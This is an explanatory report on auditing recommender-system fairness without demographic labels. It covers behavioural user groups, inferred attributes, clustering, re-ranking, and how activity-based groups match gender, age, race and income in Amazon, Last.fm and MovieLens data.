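# Inferring user groups from behaviour logs for fairness audits when demographic labels are missing

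## What a fairness audit needs and why the labels are missing

A fairness audit measures whether a system's outcomes, or the quality of its service, differ between groups of people. Suppose an online shop wants to know whether its product recommendations serve women worse than men, or poorer customers worse than richer ones. The shop knows what every customer clicked, bought and paid, and when, but it never asked for anyone's gender or income. It can work out how good the recommendations were for each customer, but it can't directly sort customers into the groups it wants to compare. Many platforms and research datasets also lack demographic labels, and auditors have come up with several substitutes.

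The shop's behaviour log records clicks, ratings, purchases, prices and times. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes data of this kind as the foundation of many fairness studies in its field. The log lacks a protected attribute, meaning a personal characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on the basis of which the law or accepted ethics forbids certain unequal treatment. A sensitive attribute is any personal characteristic whose disclosure or use can harm someone, a wider category that includes the protected attributes as well as income and health. Much of the literature treats the two terms as synonyms, including *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025). The shop's question about women concerns a protected attribute, but its question about poorer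 customers concerns income, a sensitive attribute that usually has no such protection. Boufaied and colleagues even list annual income among the legitimate inputs to a loan decision.

The audit measures disparity, the difference in average outcome or quality between two groups. To compute it, the auditor averages a quality score over the women, averages it over the men, and subtracts. This needs a score and a group label for every customer, and the log supplies only the score. Individual fairness, a rival notion, requires that similar people receive similar treatment. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that individual fairness does not require demographic data. But it would not answer the shop's question, because a system can treat similar customers alike and still do badly by women on average if women tend to shop in ways the system handles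 poorly.

### Scores for recommendations and for classifiers

Researchers usually test a recommender by hiding part of each customer's history, letting the system recommend from the rest, and checking how many of the hidden purchases turn up in its list. F1@10 looks at the top ten items. Say a customer has five hidden purchases and two of them appear among the ten. Precision, the share of the list that was right, is 2/10. Recall, the share of the hidden purchases that the list caught, is 2/5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

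F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That comes to about 0.27 here. The harmonic mean stays low unless both parts are reasonably high.

Unlike F1@10, NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) takes the order of the ten items into account. A hit at rank i counts 1/log₂(i + 1), which is 1 in first place, about 0.43 in fourth and about 0.29 in tenth. The auditor adds up these values and divides by the highest total possible given the customer's hidden purchases, which gives a score between 0 and 1. With hits in first and fourth place, the customer above scores 0.49. If the same two hits were in ninth and tenth place, the score would drop to 0.20, while F1@10 would not change.

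The highest F1@10 a customer can get depends on how many of their purchases are hidden, which is important for audits that group people by how much they buy. A customer with one hidden purchase can score at most about 0.18, even if the system ranks that purchase first, because the other nine recommendations must be wrong. With ten hidden purchases, the maximum is 1. Unless every customer has the same number of hidden purchases, part of any F1@10 gap between heavy and light buyers comes from this difference in maximum scores.

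AUC measures the performance of a classifier, such as a model that guesses from purchases whether a customer is a woman. The model gives each customer a score, and whoever uses it picks a cut-off above which the guess is "woman". AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share of women correctly identified against the share of men wrongly flagged at every possible cut-off. It is also the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen woman higher than a randomly chosen man. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ordering gets 1. At an AUC of 0.8, the model ranks one such pair in five the wrong way round. An auditor can't work out from AUC alone how many customers will be put in the wrong group, because that also depends on the cut-off and on how many of the customers are women.

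### Why nobody wrote the labels down

Labels are missing partly because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the collection of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs or political opinions, among other things (see the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). People also decline to answer. Some patients leave gender off a health survey because they worry about privacy or see no point in the question, and some job applicants withhold it when the other gender dominates the field.

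*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews about how companies deal with this. The 38 participants came from 26 organisations, and all of them worked on detecting bias or knew the rules on demographic data. They included engineers, product managers, lawyers and outside consultants. Thirty-four worked at for-profit technology companies, and 80% of the participants worked in the United States. The interviewers recruited partly through their own professional networks, so the group probably leans towards firms with some interest in fairness, and the situation at other firms may well be worse.

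Almost every interviewee described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Virtually all companies that collected their own data had gender and age, and they frequently used them to look for bias. Few practitioners outside employment, healthcare and the occasional financial service had access to data on race, and most did not try to test for racial bias. One practitioner, who worked in social media, reported that people ask "Where's race?" at every assessment. Judging by these interviews, the shop in the example is a little unusual in not knowing its customers' gender, but it would be entirely ordinary for it not to know their race.

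Legal prohibitions were only some of the obstacles that Andrus and colleagues heard about. Privacy teams, even in American companies, followed the GDPR principle of collecting no more data than necessary, which often blocked requests for new data. Lawyers worried that measuring discrimination without a plan to fix it would create evidence for a lawsuit against the company. Others feared bad publicity, since a firm with a poor record on data would have to explain why it now wanted to know its users' race. Asking users for the data does not work very well either. An interviewee from finance said that optional surveys got extremely low response rates. When a social media team asked users whether they would share more about themselves, the consensus was no, because users suspected that the platform would use the information to decide what to keep from them. Even a filled-in field can be ambiguous.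 On one platform, the gender value "unknown" covered both users who had never answered and users who had refused.

Some organisations hold group labels but keep them from the staff who build their models. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in American fair lending, where firms have tested their credit models for discrimination for decades. Lenders were nervous about asking customers for their race. Many had an alternative, because the federal consumer finance regulator had indicated that they could estimate race from surname and address using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The compliance team typically holds the demographic data and never shows them to the model builders, to prevent them from using race in a model. One engineer complained that builders had to change a model without seeing the analysis that had found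 a problem with it.

Neglect is another reason the labels are missing, since teams are unlikely to collect a label that no law requires and no manager wants. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners with projects across 23 countries and found that teams often put fairness behind model performance, deadlines and missing features.

Academic researchers are more constrained in one respect, because they must use public datasets as they are. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) lists 21 datasets that fairness researchers had used. Earlier studies had grouped users by age in only four of them: two sets of listening records from the music service Last.FM, a survey of sushi preferences, and MovieLens 1M, which contains a million film ratings with the raters' gender, age and occupation. For six of the datasets, including the Netflix ratings,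 the survey lists no attribute for dividing users or items into groups. It does not list race for any dataset, although anti-discrimination law emphasizes race. The Amazon reviews, which are the largest collection listed and the most similar to the shop's own log, do not give users' gender directly.

The situation has changed little since. Demand for audits has grown. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires independent bias audits of AI used in employment decisions, but *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), which cites the law, describes getting the data for such tests as a significant challenge. According to Tomar's *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data. Yet Wang and colleagues find that most methods for making AI fairer assume complete labels. Researchers who study missing labels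 often delete some from a complete dataset, and these deletions may look nothing like the pattern of real refusals. If the people who decline to state their race are the ones a system treats worst, an audit of those who answered will make the system look fairer than it is.

Tomar tested how missing labels affect an audit procedure that chooses the best of five ways to train or adjust a model. Using four prediction tasks from American census survey data, he hid varying shares of the race and sex labels from the training and adjustment steps but kept all of them for measuring disparities. Hiding labels changed the choice in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with every label present but a different random seed, and hence partly different data, changed it in 54%. So missing labels changed the choice less often than ordinary noise did, but this result doesn't cover the shop's case, because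 the shop has no labels for measuring disparities.

### Four substitutes for a label

An auditor with only a log can define behavioural groups, which are based directly on what the log shows. In *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) ranked shoppers from Amazon's review data by number of interactions, total spending, or the highest price paid for an item, and separated the top 5% from the rest. They then compared F1@10 and NDCG@10 between the two groups. Anyone with a log of purchases and prices can do the same, and grouping by number of interactions doesn't require prices.

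The auditor can instead train a model to predict the missing characteristic. The prediction is called an inferred attribute. BISG infers attributes from names and addresses. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (2025) tests how well simple models predict personal attributes from the purchase histories of thousands of American consumers, who also reported their demographics, health and lifestyle. The models predict better with more data, and Amazon has far more than the researchers had.

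Another option is a clustering algorithm, which groups people with similar records without anyone defining the groups in advance. Wang and colleagues describe a method, KSMOTE, that uses the clusters as proxies for demographic groups, then adds examples to the training data until the clusters are balanced. They warn that the clusters are not guaranteed to match the demographic groups of interest.

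Finally, some researchers make the labels up. In *Reproducing FACTER*, Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026) gave users in an Amazon dataset of film and television reviews a gender, age band and occupation in the proportions found in MovieLens. They state that these synthetic labels do not reflect the real users. Any gap in an ordinary recommender's quality between "women" and "men" labelled this way would be due to chance. The labels were useful here because the recommender under test, a language model, received them as part of its input, so the researchers could see whether its suggestions changed with the label.

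These substitutes differ in whether they are meant to identify who a person is or only to describe what the person did. An auditor can easily confuse the two. Wang and colleagues report that some researchers inferred the gender of Amazon users from the clothes they bought. A man who mostly buys dresses for his wife belongs in a group defined as "customers who buy women's clothing", but if the group is labelled "women", the same purchases misclassify him and his recommendations count towards the women's average.

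A behavioural group rarely contains the wrong users unless the log is faulty or a family shares an account. However, the group may not match the people the auditor is worried about, since a customer who spends little at this shop may be poor, or may be rich and shop elsewhere. An inferred attribute addresses the shop's real question but will be wrong for some customers, and an auditor can check this only with a sample of true labels. A cluster describes behaviour, but treating it as a demographic group, as KSMOTE does, turns it into a claim about identity, usually without any true labels to test that claim. Synthetic labels describe neither the behaviour nor the identity of the people in the data.

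The practitioners whom Andrus and colleagues interviewed mostly made modest use of proxies, observed variables that stand in for unobserved ones. They rarely used inferred attributes in practice, and one, from the hiring sector, was surprised that anyone would. Some looked at a loosely related variable, such as a user's subscription tier when the concern was socio-economic status, and treated it as a weak signal. If they found a large gap between tiers, they inspected the system more closely, but they did not report the gap as one between rich and poor. Andrus and colleagues think this approach is defensible, but warn that once a proxy becomes routine, people may stop asking how well it fits.

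## Grouping users by activity, spending and price

To build a behavioural group, an auditor computes one number per customer from the log, sorts the customers by it, and chooses a cutoff. Several later studies copy the method that Li and colleagues used on Amazon shoppers, including their cutoff. If the online shop grouped its customers this way, the gap it found would depend heavily on the number and cutoff it chose.

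### Three rankings of Amazon shoppers

Li and colleagues treated three product categories as separate datasets: Beauty, with 22,363 users, Grocery and Gourmet Food, with 14,681, and Health and Personal Care, with 38,609. The reviews date from May 1996 to July 2014, and the public version they used leaves out users and products with fewer than five reviews. Each review counts as a purchase, so anything a customer bought without reviewing it is missing from their record. The procedure has five steps:

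1. Set aside 10% of the interactions for testing and another 10% for tuning, and keep the remaining 80% as training data.
2. From the training data, work out each user's number of interactions, total spending, and highest price paid for a single item.
3. Rank the users by one of these numbers. Label the top 5% "advantaged" and everyone else "disadvantaged".
4. Train a recommender on all users together, without telling it who is in which group.
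5. Score each user's top ten recommendations against the purchases set aside for testing, and average the scores within each group.

In Grocery, the top 5% comes to about 734 people. The difference between the two averages is called user-oriented group fairness (UGF):

UGF = | (1/|Z₁|) Σ_{i in Z₁} M(i) − (1/|Z₂|) Σ_{i in Z₂} M(i) |

Z₁ and Z₂ are the two groups, |Z₁| and |Z₂| are their sizes, and M(i) is user i's score, such as F1@10. A higher UGF means a less fair system, despite the name.

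Li and colleagues tested four recommenders. One of them, NeuMF, is a neural network that learns a profile of each user and each item from past interactions. These are its results for Grocery, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Users ranked by | F1@10, top 5% | F1@10, the rest | F1@10 gap | NDCG@10 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of interactions | 36.02 | 12.51 | 23.51 | 32.21 |
| Total spending | 33.16 | 12.82 | 20.34 | 27.43 |
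| Highest price paid | 22.84 | 13.98 | 8.86 | 13.41 |

The recommendations are the same in all three rows because the recommender never saw the groups. Only the way users are grouped differs, yet the F1@10 gap between groups based on highest price is well under half the gap between groups based on number of interactions. This held for every recommender and category. The gap ranged from 12 to 24 points when Li and colleagues ranked users by interactions, and from 5 to 9 points when they ranked them by highest price.

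They give two possible reasons for the smaller gap. First, the highest price someone has paid does not reflect how their purchases add up over time, so it is a less informative measure of activity. A single expensive purchase could put an occasional customer in the top group. Second, the price of the most expensive product in a category limits how far apart the groups can be. No user in the Grocery training data had bought an item costing $160 or more, so the top 5% by price differ less from other users than the top 5% by interactions do.

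Li and colleagues use all three rankings as measures of activity. They assume that people who use a shopping site more tend to buy more, spend more and have bigger budgets. They do not claim that the top 5% by spending are rich, and whether such groups match income or any other personal characteristic is a separate question.

Part of the F1@10 gap arises because customers with more hidden purchases have higher maximum scores. When a tenth of the interactions are hidden, a customer with 30 purchases has about three hidden and can score at most 46. A customer with only one hidden purchase can score at most 18, half the active group's average of 36.

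Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *In-processing User Constrained Dominant Sets for User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, hid one item per user, which gives everyone the same maximum F1@10 of 18. NeuMF's F1@10 gaps between more and less active users were then only about one point on each of three datasets. The datasets (product opinions, film ratings and visits to places) differ from those in the other study, so the two studies are not cleanly comparable. The more active users still did better on NDCG@10, by 2.0, 9.4 and 8.2 points.

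### Why active users get better recommendations

Most recommenders rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the records of people with similar histories. In a common version, the system gives each user and item a list of numbers (64 in Li and colleagues' experiments) and predicts that a user will like an item if their lists match well. For each purchase in the training data, the system picks an item the user never bought and adjusts the numbers so that the purchased item scores higher than the other. A customer with 30 purchases therefore causes six times as many adjustments in each pass through the data as a customer with five.

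Active customers benefit because their own numbers fit their tastes better and because they have more influence on the items' numbers, which all users share. Suppose heavy buyers drink a certain coffee every morning and light buyers only give it as a present. The coffee's numbers will mostly reflect the morning drinkers, so the system may suggest filter papers to a light buyer who wants gift wrap.

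Han and colleagues measured how strongly each user affected the adjustments during one pass of training, and found that active users contributed more. To counter this, their method finds active users similar to each less active user and pulls the less active user's numbers towards theirs during training. On the film ratings, NeuMF's NDCG@10 for less active users rose from 44.1 to 50.3, while the score for active users hardly changed (53.5 to 53.9). This is decent evidence that a shortage of training data, rather than unpredictable taste, accounts for much of the gap.

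Having less data to train user profiles probably doesn't account for the whole gap between less active and more active users. Rahmani and Dehghan (2022), in *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, tested six recommenders on eight datasets. MostPop, which recommends the most popular items to everyone and has no user profiles to train, had the largest average gap. On Epinions, a site for product opinions, its NDCG@10 was 5.7 for the most active 5% of users and 2.9 for the rest. They suggest that less active users interact with more obscure items, which MostPop never recommends. Active users also have more held-out test items, so any fixed list is more likely to include some of them.

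### Re-ranking and its cost

Li and colleagues' own remedy leaves the trained recommender alone and changes the lists it produces. The recommender first draws up a longer list of N candidates for each user, with a predicted preference score S_ij for user i and item j. An optimiser then chooses K of the candidates for every user at once (K is ten in the experiments). It solves this problem:

maximise Σ_i Σ_j W_ij S_ij, subject to UGF < ε and Σ_j W_ij = K for every user i

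W_ij is 1 if item j stays on user i's list and 0 otherwise, and ε is the largest gap the operator will accept. There are too many combinations to check them all, so Li and colleagues used a commercial solver that looks for a good solution without guaranteeing the best one. They then sorted the chosen items by their original scores.

When users were ranked by number of interactions, re-ranking NeuMF's recommendations on Grocery cut the F1@10 gap between active users and everyone else from 23.51 points to 5.82. Most of the reduction came from active users, whose average fell from 36.02 to 20.81, while the average for everyone else rose from 12.51 to 14.99. The overall average still rose, from 14.51 to 15.48, because less active users far outnumber active ones. When Li and colleagues ranked users by highest price instead, the top 5% ended up with a slightly lower NDCG@10 than everyone else,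 38.79 against 39.00.

According to Rahmani and Dehghan, Li and colleagues assumed that the optimiser knows which candidates each user will go on to buy, which it needs to calculate the user's F1@10. A working shop doesn't have this information, so it could not count on the same results. Rahmani and Dehghan instead had the optimiser estimate relevance from the training data. Re-ranking still narrowed the gap by 42% on average, and overall NDCG@10 rose by 4.4%.

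Re-ranking can narrow the gap between groups by making recommendations worse for active users without improving them for less active users. When Han and colleagues applied it to NeuMF's film recommendations, the NDCG@10 of active users fell from 53.5 to 50.7, while that of less active users stayed at 44.1. An auditor who reports only UGF would count the narrower gap as progress, so it is better to report both group averages as well.

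Re-ranking to make recommendations fairer across user groups can also harm suppliers. *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization* (Rahmani, Naghiaei and Deldjoo, 2024) compared re-ranking for users, for suppliers and for both across eight datasets and four recommenders. Re-ranking for users alone improved accuracy and narrowed the gap between user groups, but it made the bias against suppliers of less popular items much worse. Re-ranking for both made recommendations fairer to users and suppliers, and raised overall accuracy slightly, from 0.2832 to 0.2868.

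### Taste for popular items

Rahmani and Dehghan also tested grouping users by the number of popular items in their records, separating the top 20% of users from the rest. They counted an item as popular if it was among the top 20% of items by number of interactions. For comparison, they used the original grouping, which separated the top 5% of users by number of interactions.

The two groupings produced quite different results. On Epinions, NeuMF's NDCG@10 gap was 4.36 points when users were grouped by activity and 2.65 when they were grouped by popular items. On the music service Last.fm, active users scored slightly lower than the rest (3.94 against 4.16), but users with many popular items scored almost twice as high as the others (6.82 against 3.48). Rahmani and Dehghan conclude that the 5% activity cutoff does not work on Last.fm and that grouping by popular items seems to generalise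 better.

The Last.fm result is less reliable than it looks. The group sizes and interaction counts that Rahmani and Dehghan list imply that the 90 "most active" users averaged about 27 interactions in the training data, while the 359 users in the popular-items group averaged about 33. If the 90 were the most active, no larger group could have a higher average, so either the counts are wrong or the activity group contains the wrong users.

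Even a correct ranking might not separate Last.fm users well. In the version Rahmani and colleagues describe, 73% of users have at least 20 interactions in the training data, and none has as many as 50. The most active users therefore can't be much more active than the typical user, so a small gap between them would not be surprising.

Rahmani and Dehghan changed both the cutoff and the criterion, so we can't tell from this comparison which one made the difference. Testing the top 5% by popular items, or the top 20% by activity, would have helped to separate the two.

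The Last.fm figures also show a weakness in the UGF formula. It takes the absolute value of the difference between groups, so an auditor can't tell which group did worse. Rahmani and colleagues keep the sign in their 2024 version, which seems wise, especially when a group is labelled "advantaged" before anyone has measured whether it is.

### Bundle buyers and communities of readers

Some shops sell bundles as well as single items, and their customers differ in which they prefer. Nguyen, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025), in *A Reproducibility Study of Product-side Fairness in Bundle Recommendation*, grouped users by the ratio of their interactions with bundles to their interactions with single items. They classed users with a ratio above 1.1 as bundle-oriented, those below 0.9 as item-oriented, and the rest as neutral. They chose these cutoffs after looking at the distribution of ratios,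 and acknowledge that other values might suit other datasets.

The groups differed greatly in size. Among 18,528 users of the music service NetEase, where the bundles are playlists, 498 were bundle-oriented and 17,790 were item-oriented. On iFashion, where the bundles are outfits, 5,565 of 53,897 users were bundle-oriented. The ratio is undefined for customers who have bought only bundles, so an auditor has to decide which group to put them in.

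Nguyen and colleagues measured whether popular and unpopular products received a fair share of places in the recommendations. The distribution was generally fairer in lists for bundle-oriented users, but the results depended on the measure. For single items, two measures ranked the three user groups in exactly opposite orders. The shop could use the same user groups to compare recommendation quality, though this study's results don't show what it would find.

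Clustering lets an auditor group users without choosing a cutoff. Rahmani and Dehghan suggest trying k-means, an algorithm that sorts records into a fixed number of clusters around typical examples. *SimGym* (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) used it at the e-commerce company Shopify, as part of a system in which AI agents imitate a shop's customers to test new page designs. It sorted visits into five clusters, using features including each visit's length, searches, products viewed and purchases. Across 50 shops, 59% of visits ended almost at once, 26% were by "skimmers", and 2.4% were by people ready to buy. Because the clusters contain visits, the same customer can be in different clusters on different days. For a fairness audit, the shop would first have to combine each customer's visits.

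News sites record clicks but usually no purchases or prices. *Understanding the Information Cocoon*, a 2025 study of how narrow people's news feeds become, shows how to find groups in such data. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025) represents the click log of Microsoft News as a network, with a point for each reader, a point for each article, and a line for each click. The Louvain algorithm then divides the network into communities with many lines inside them and few between them. It looks for a division with high modularity:

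Q = (1/2m) Σ_{i,j} (A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m), counting only pairs i, j in the same community

Here m is the number of lines in the network, A_ij is 1 if a line joins points i and j and 0 otherwise, and k_i is the number of lines at point i. The subtracted term is roughly the number of lines expected between i and j by chance, given how many each point has. Louvain starts with every point in a community of its own and moves points one at a time to whichever neighbouring community raises Q the most. When no move raises Q, it merges each community into a single point and starts again. A community might contain football articles and the people who read them.

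Steindl, Kolb and Neidhardt (2025) apply the idea to fairness in *Beyond Demographics*. They run Louvain on reader interactions from a real news platform and evaluate recommenders across the resulting communities. Steindl's *Evaluating the Fairness of News Recommender Algorithms Within Detected User Communities* (2024) had already addressed this subject. Such an evaluation could reveal, for example, that a recommender neglects readers of local politics even if they click as often as everyone else, which ranking users by activity would not show.

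Louvain can produce different communities if it visits the points in a different order, so an auditor should run it several times and check whether the gap persists. UGF compares only two groups. With a dozen communities, the auditor could compare the best-served with the worst-served, but the gap between them tends to grow with the number of communities even when all the variation is due to chance.

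### Measuring price preference

Suppose the shop suspects that its recommender works poorly for people who prefer cheap products. It could rank customers by the highest price they have paid, as Li and colleagues did in 2021, but that ranking depends heavily on what kinds of products people buy. Someone who always buys the cheapest laptop will rank above someone who always buys the most expensive tea.

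*SimGym* instead compares the highest price a customer browsed with the average price they paid, which requires a record of what customers looked at as well as what they bought. It labels customers "budget" if the gap is more than 50%, "mid-range" if it is 30–50%, and "premium" if it is less than 30%. It also adjusts for product category, since prices vary more for some goods than for others.

The two measures can easily contradict each other. One customer might look at lamps costing up to 200 dollars and buy one for 90, while another looks at candles costing up to 12 dollars and buys one for 10. By highest price paid, the lamp buyer ranks far above the candle buyer. The gap between the highest price browsed and the price paid, as a share of the highest price browsed, is 55% for the lamp buyer and 17% for the candle buyer. Without an adjustment for category, this second measure classes the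 lamp buyer as a budget shopper and the candle buyer as a premium one. Which measure is more useful depends on whether the auditor wants to know how much people pay or how they choose among the things they look at.

Neither measure comes with much evidence that it captures a stable preference. In 77% of comparisons, the SimGym agents correctly predicted whether a new design would raise or lower the rate at which customers put items in their baskets. Without their customer profiles, they were correct in 44%. But the test removed all five traits in the profiles together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of price sensitivity. The browsing measure can't classify customers who browse but never buy, and it needs browsing records that Amazon's review data doesn't contain.

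A simple price measure can be badly misleading, as a study of wine purchases shows. In *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026) studied 311,089 transactions by 23,721 customers of an online alcohol retailer in Taiwan. They divided wines into nine price tiers and fitted a model that estimates each customer's preference for each tier, after allowing for region and grape. They then checked which preferences were correlated.

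Customers who liked one expensive tier tended to like the neighbouring tiers too, with correlations of about 0.5. The main division was between customers who liked the second-cheapest tier, at roughly 16 to 31 US dollars a bottle, and those who didn't. People who liked it tended to dislike more expensive wines, with a correlation of −0.35 for bottles at 63 to 94 dollars. Liking the cheapest tier, below 16 dollars, however, had little to do with liking most other tiers and had a mild positive correlation with liking the most expensive ones.

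Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that premium buyers often buy cheap bottles too, as add-ons, to try something or for casual occasions. This is plausible, but the correlations are between preferences estimated by a model rather than actual purchases. The estimates for the top tiers are also the least reliable, because only 9% of customers ever bought a bottle above about $313.

Still, a group defined as "customers who buy the cheapest wine" may mix people on a tight budget with collectors buying wine to cook with. Average price can also mislead. A customer who buys one bottle for 10 dollars and another for 400 has an average of 205, which is far from either price. For this retailer, the share of a customer's bottles in each tier would be more informative.

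### How cutoffs and product categories change the groups

A cutoff such as "the top 5%" fixes the size of a group, but the level of activity or price needed to qualify differs between datasets. In Li and colleagues' Beauty data, 3.6% of users had at least 20 interactions, so a customer with 20 was in the top 5%. In Grocery, 6.4% had at least 20, so the same customer might not have been. The differences are larger for price. A customer whose most expensive purchase cost 100 dollars would be in the top 5% in Grocery, where only 2.4% of users had bought an item for 80 dollars or more, but not in Health, where 5.2% had bought one for at least 160 dollars.

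The same person can also be both active and inactive, because each dataset covers a single category. Someone who buys groceries every week and shampoo twice a year is active in Grocery and inactive in Beauty. If the online shop pooled all its categories, the set of active customers would change again, and the top group by highest price would probably be mostly people who had bought a television.

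An auditor can instead fix the threshold, for example by calling anyone with at least 50 interactions active. The groups are then defined the same way in every dataset, but their sizes vary widely. Rahmani and colleagues report that 47% of MovieLens users meet this threshold, compared with 25% on Gowalla (a record of visits to places), 8% on Epinions and none on Last.fm.

Ties are another problem, because interactions are counted in whole numbers. If the 5% cutoff falls among customers with 21 purchases each, the software has to put some of them in the active group and leave out the rest. The shop should therefore repeat its audit with several cutoffs, such as the top 5%, 10% and 20%, and report the number of purchases or dollars at each one. If the gap appears only at 5%, it may be limited to a few hundred unusual customers.

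## How far behavioural groups match gender, age, race and income

If the online shop finds that its most active 5% of customers get much better recommendations than everyone else, its managers will probably ask whether those customers are mostly men or mostly well off. The shop can't tell from its own log, but researchers have compared behaviour with demographics in a few datasets that record both. Activity and spending differ on average between demographic groups, but they vary much more among people in the same group, and which group is more active or spends more depends on the service.

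### Purchase days on Amazon

The data most like the shop's come from 5,027 American Amazon customers. Berke, Calacci and colleagues (2024) published more than 1.8 million of their purchases, made between 2018 and 2022, in *Open e-commerce 1.0, five years of crowdsourced U.S. Amazon purchase histories*. The customers exported their own histories, agreed to publication, and reported their gender, age, race, household income and household size in a survey. The classifiers trained on these data predict customers' demographics from their purchases, whereas the analysis here measures how active customers in each demographic group are.

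Berke, Calacci and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Amazon Effects and the Limited Impact of COVID-19*, measured activity in purchase days, the number of different days in a month on which a customer bought something. They took each customer's median month, leaving out November and December, and fitted a linear regression to 3,961 customers:

purchase days = a + b₁ × (woman) + b₂ × (aged 18–34) + b₃ × (income under $50,000) + … + error

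Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits the customer and 0 if it doesn't. The remaining terms cover the other age and income groups, race and ethnicity, household size and state of residence. The fitted coefficients minimise the sum of squared errors. A coefficient is the average difference, in days per month, between customers who fit the description and otherwise similar customers who don't.

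| Characteristic (compared with) | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Woman (man) | +0.25 | +0.82 |
| Aged 18–34 (35–54) | −0.65 | −0.81 |
| Aged 55 or over (35–54) | −0.05* | −0.08* |
| Income under $50,000 ($50,000–99,999) | −0.37 | −0.68 |
| Income $100,000 or more ($50,000–99,999) | +0.67 | +1.00 |
| Black (not Black) | −0.40 | −0.17* |
| Lives alone (household of two) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Household of four or more (household of two) | +0.16* | +0.55 |
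| Share of variation explained by all variables | 8.7% | 10.9% |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

In early 2022 the average customer bought something on 3.3 days a month. The gap of 0.82 days between women and men is about a quarter of that average, but it is small compared with the differences between individuals. A quarter of customers bought on one day a month or fewer, a quarter on five or more, and the most active on 25. All the variables together explain about 9% of the variation in 2018 and 11% in 2022. Predicting each customer's purchase days from all these variables would give typical errors only about 6% smaller than guessing the average every time. Even the 11% is slightly too high, because the regression has about 60 terms, most of them for states, and that many terms would explain one or two per cent of the variation in pure noise.

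The regression describes averages, but the shop wants to know who is in its top 5%. As a rough illustration, suppose purchase days within each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.5 days. Women, who are 53% of the men and women in the sample, would then make up about 64% of the top 5%. Customers with household incomes of $100,000 or more, who are 25% of the sample, would make up a little over 40% of the top group, but more than a fifth of that group would still have household incomes below $50,000. Real purchase days are skewed, with many customers near zero and a few above 20, so the true top group could well be more lopsided. Even so, being in it would be a poor proxy for being a woman or having a high income.

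None of the race coefficients for 2022 is statistically significant, but activity and race may still be related. The sample includes only 448 Black customers, and the uncertainty range for their coefficient is about −0.7 to +0.4 days, so a gap as large as the one for low incomes remains possible. In 2018, Black customers bought significantly less often than others.

The changes between the two years also show why checking a match once is not enough. From 2018 to 2022, purchase days nearly doubled overall, but the gap between women and men more than tripled. An activity group that was nearly balanced by gender in 2018 would have leaned noticeably female in 2022, even if the shop had kept the same definition.

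Li and colleagues assumed that active shoppers tend to spend more and have bigger budgets, and the Amazon data support this on average. Monthly spending and monthly purchase days correlated at 0.70. Customers with higher incomes spent more, but they also bought more products on more days. Berke and colleagues suggest that their higher spending may partly reflect buying more items more often, rather than just buying more expensive ones. Ranking customers by total spending will therefore put many of the same people at the top as ranking them by activity, and the shop shouldn't assume that they favour expensive goods.

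The sample differs greatly from the US adult population. People aged 18 to 34 make up 51% of the sample, compared with 29% of American adults, and people aged 55 or over make up 10.5%, compared with 38%. Everyone in the regression volunteered their data and had bought from Amazon in both 2018 and 2022, so newer customers are missing. Larger households buy more often, perhaps because several people share one account. If so, some "heavy buyers" are actually families.

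### Listeners and film raters

In *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021) examined 358,868 Last.fm users and the 6,040 film raters in MovieLens 1M. They trained a collaborative-filtering recommender, hid a fifth of each test user's items, and scored the recommendations with NDCG. Scores were lower for women than for men on both datasets and tended to fall with age.

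Neophytou and colleagues then trained a second model, an explainable boosting machine, to predict each user's NDCG. Its inputs were usage (total listens on Last.fm, films rated on MovieLens), taste for popular items, age, gender and, for Last.fm, country. As a control, they also included the last digit of each user's ID number, which should have no effect. The model adds up a separate contribution from each input, so researchers can rank the inputs by how much they change the prediction. Usage ranked first on both datasets, and taste for popular items ranked second. All the demographic features ranked lower, with age the highest of them.

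So an auditor who groups users by activity is using a trait closely tied to recommendation quality. But usage also differed by gender and age. Neophytou and colleagues split the Last.fm users into seven buckets by usage. The lowest bucket held 16% of the women and 13% of the men, and the highest held 11% of the women and 16% of the men.

These percentages start from gender, whereas an auditor starts from a bucket and wants to know who is in it. Converting one into the other also requires the overall number of women and men:

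share of women in a bucket = (W × w) / (W × w + M × m)

Among users whose gender is known, the share of women in a bucket is Ww / (Ww + Mm), where W and M are the shares of women and men among all users, and w and m are the fractions of women and of men who fall into the bucket. On Last.fm, 24% of users are women, 67% are men and 9% gave no gender. Women are therefore (0.24 × 0.16) / (0.24 × 0.16 + 0.67 × 0.13), or about 31%, of the lowest bucket and (0.24 × 0.11) / (0.24 × 0.11 + 0.67 × 0.16), or about 20%, of the highest, compared with 26% of all users whose gender is known.

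The calculation for age is simpler because Neophytou and colleagues made their seven age groups roughly equal in size. The oldest group is everyone aged 34 or over.

| Last.fm users | Women, as a share of those with known gender | Aged 34 or over, as a share of those with known age |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 26% | 14% |
| Lowest usage bucket | 31% | 27% |
| Highest usage bucket | 20% | 9% |

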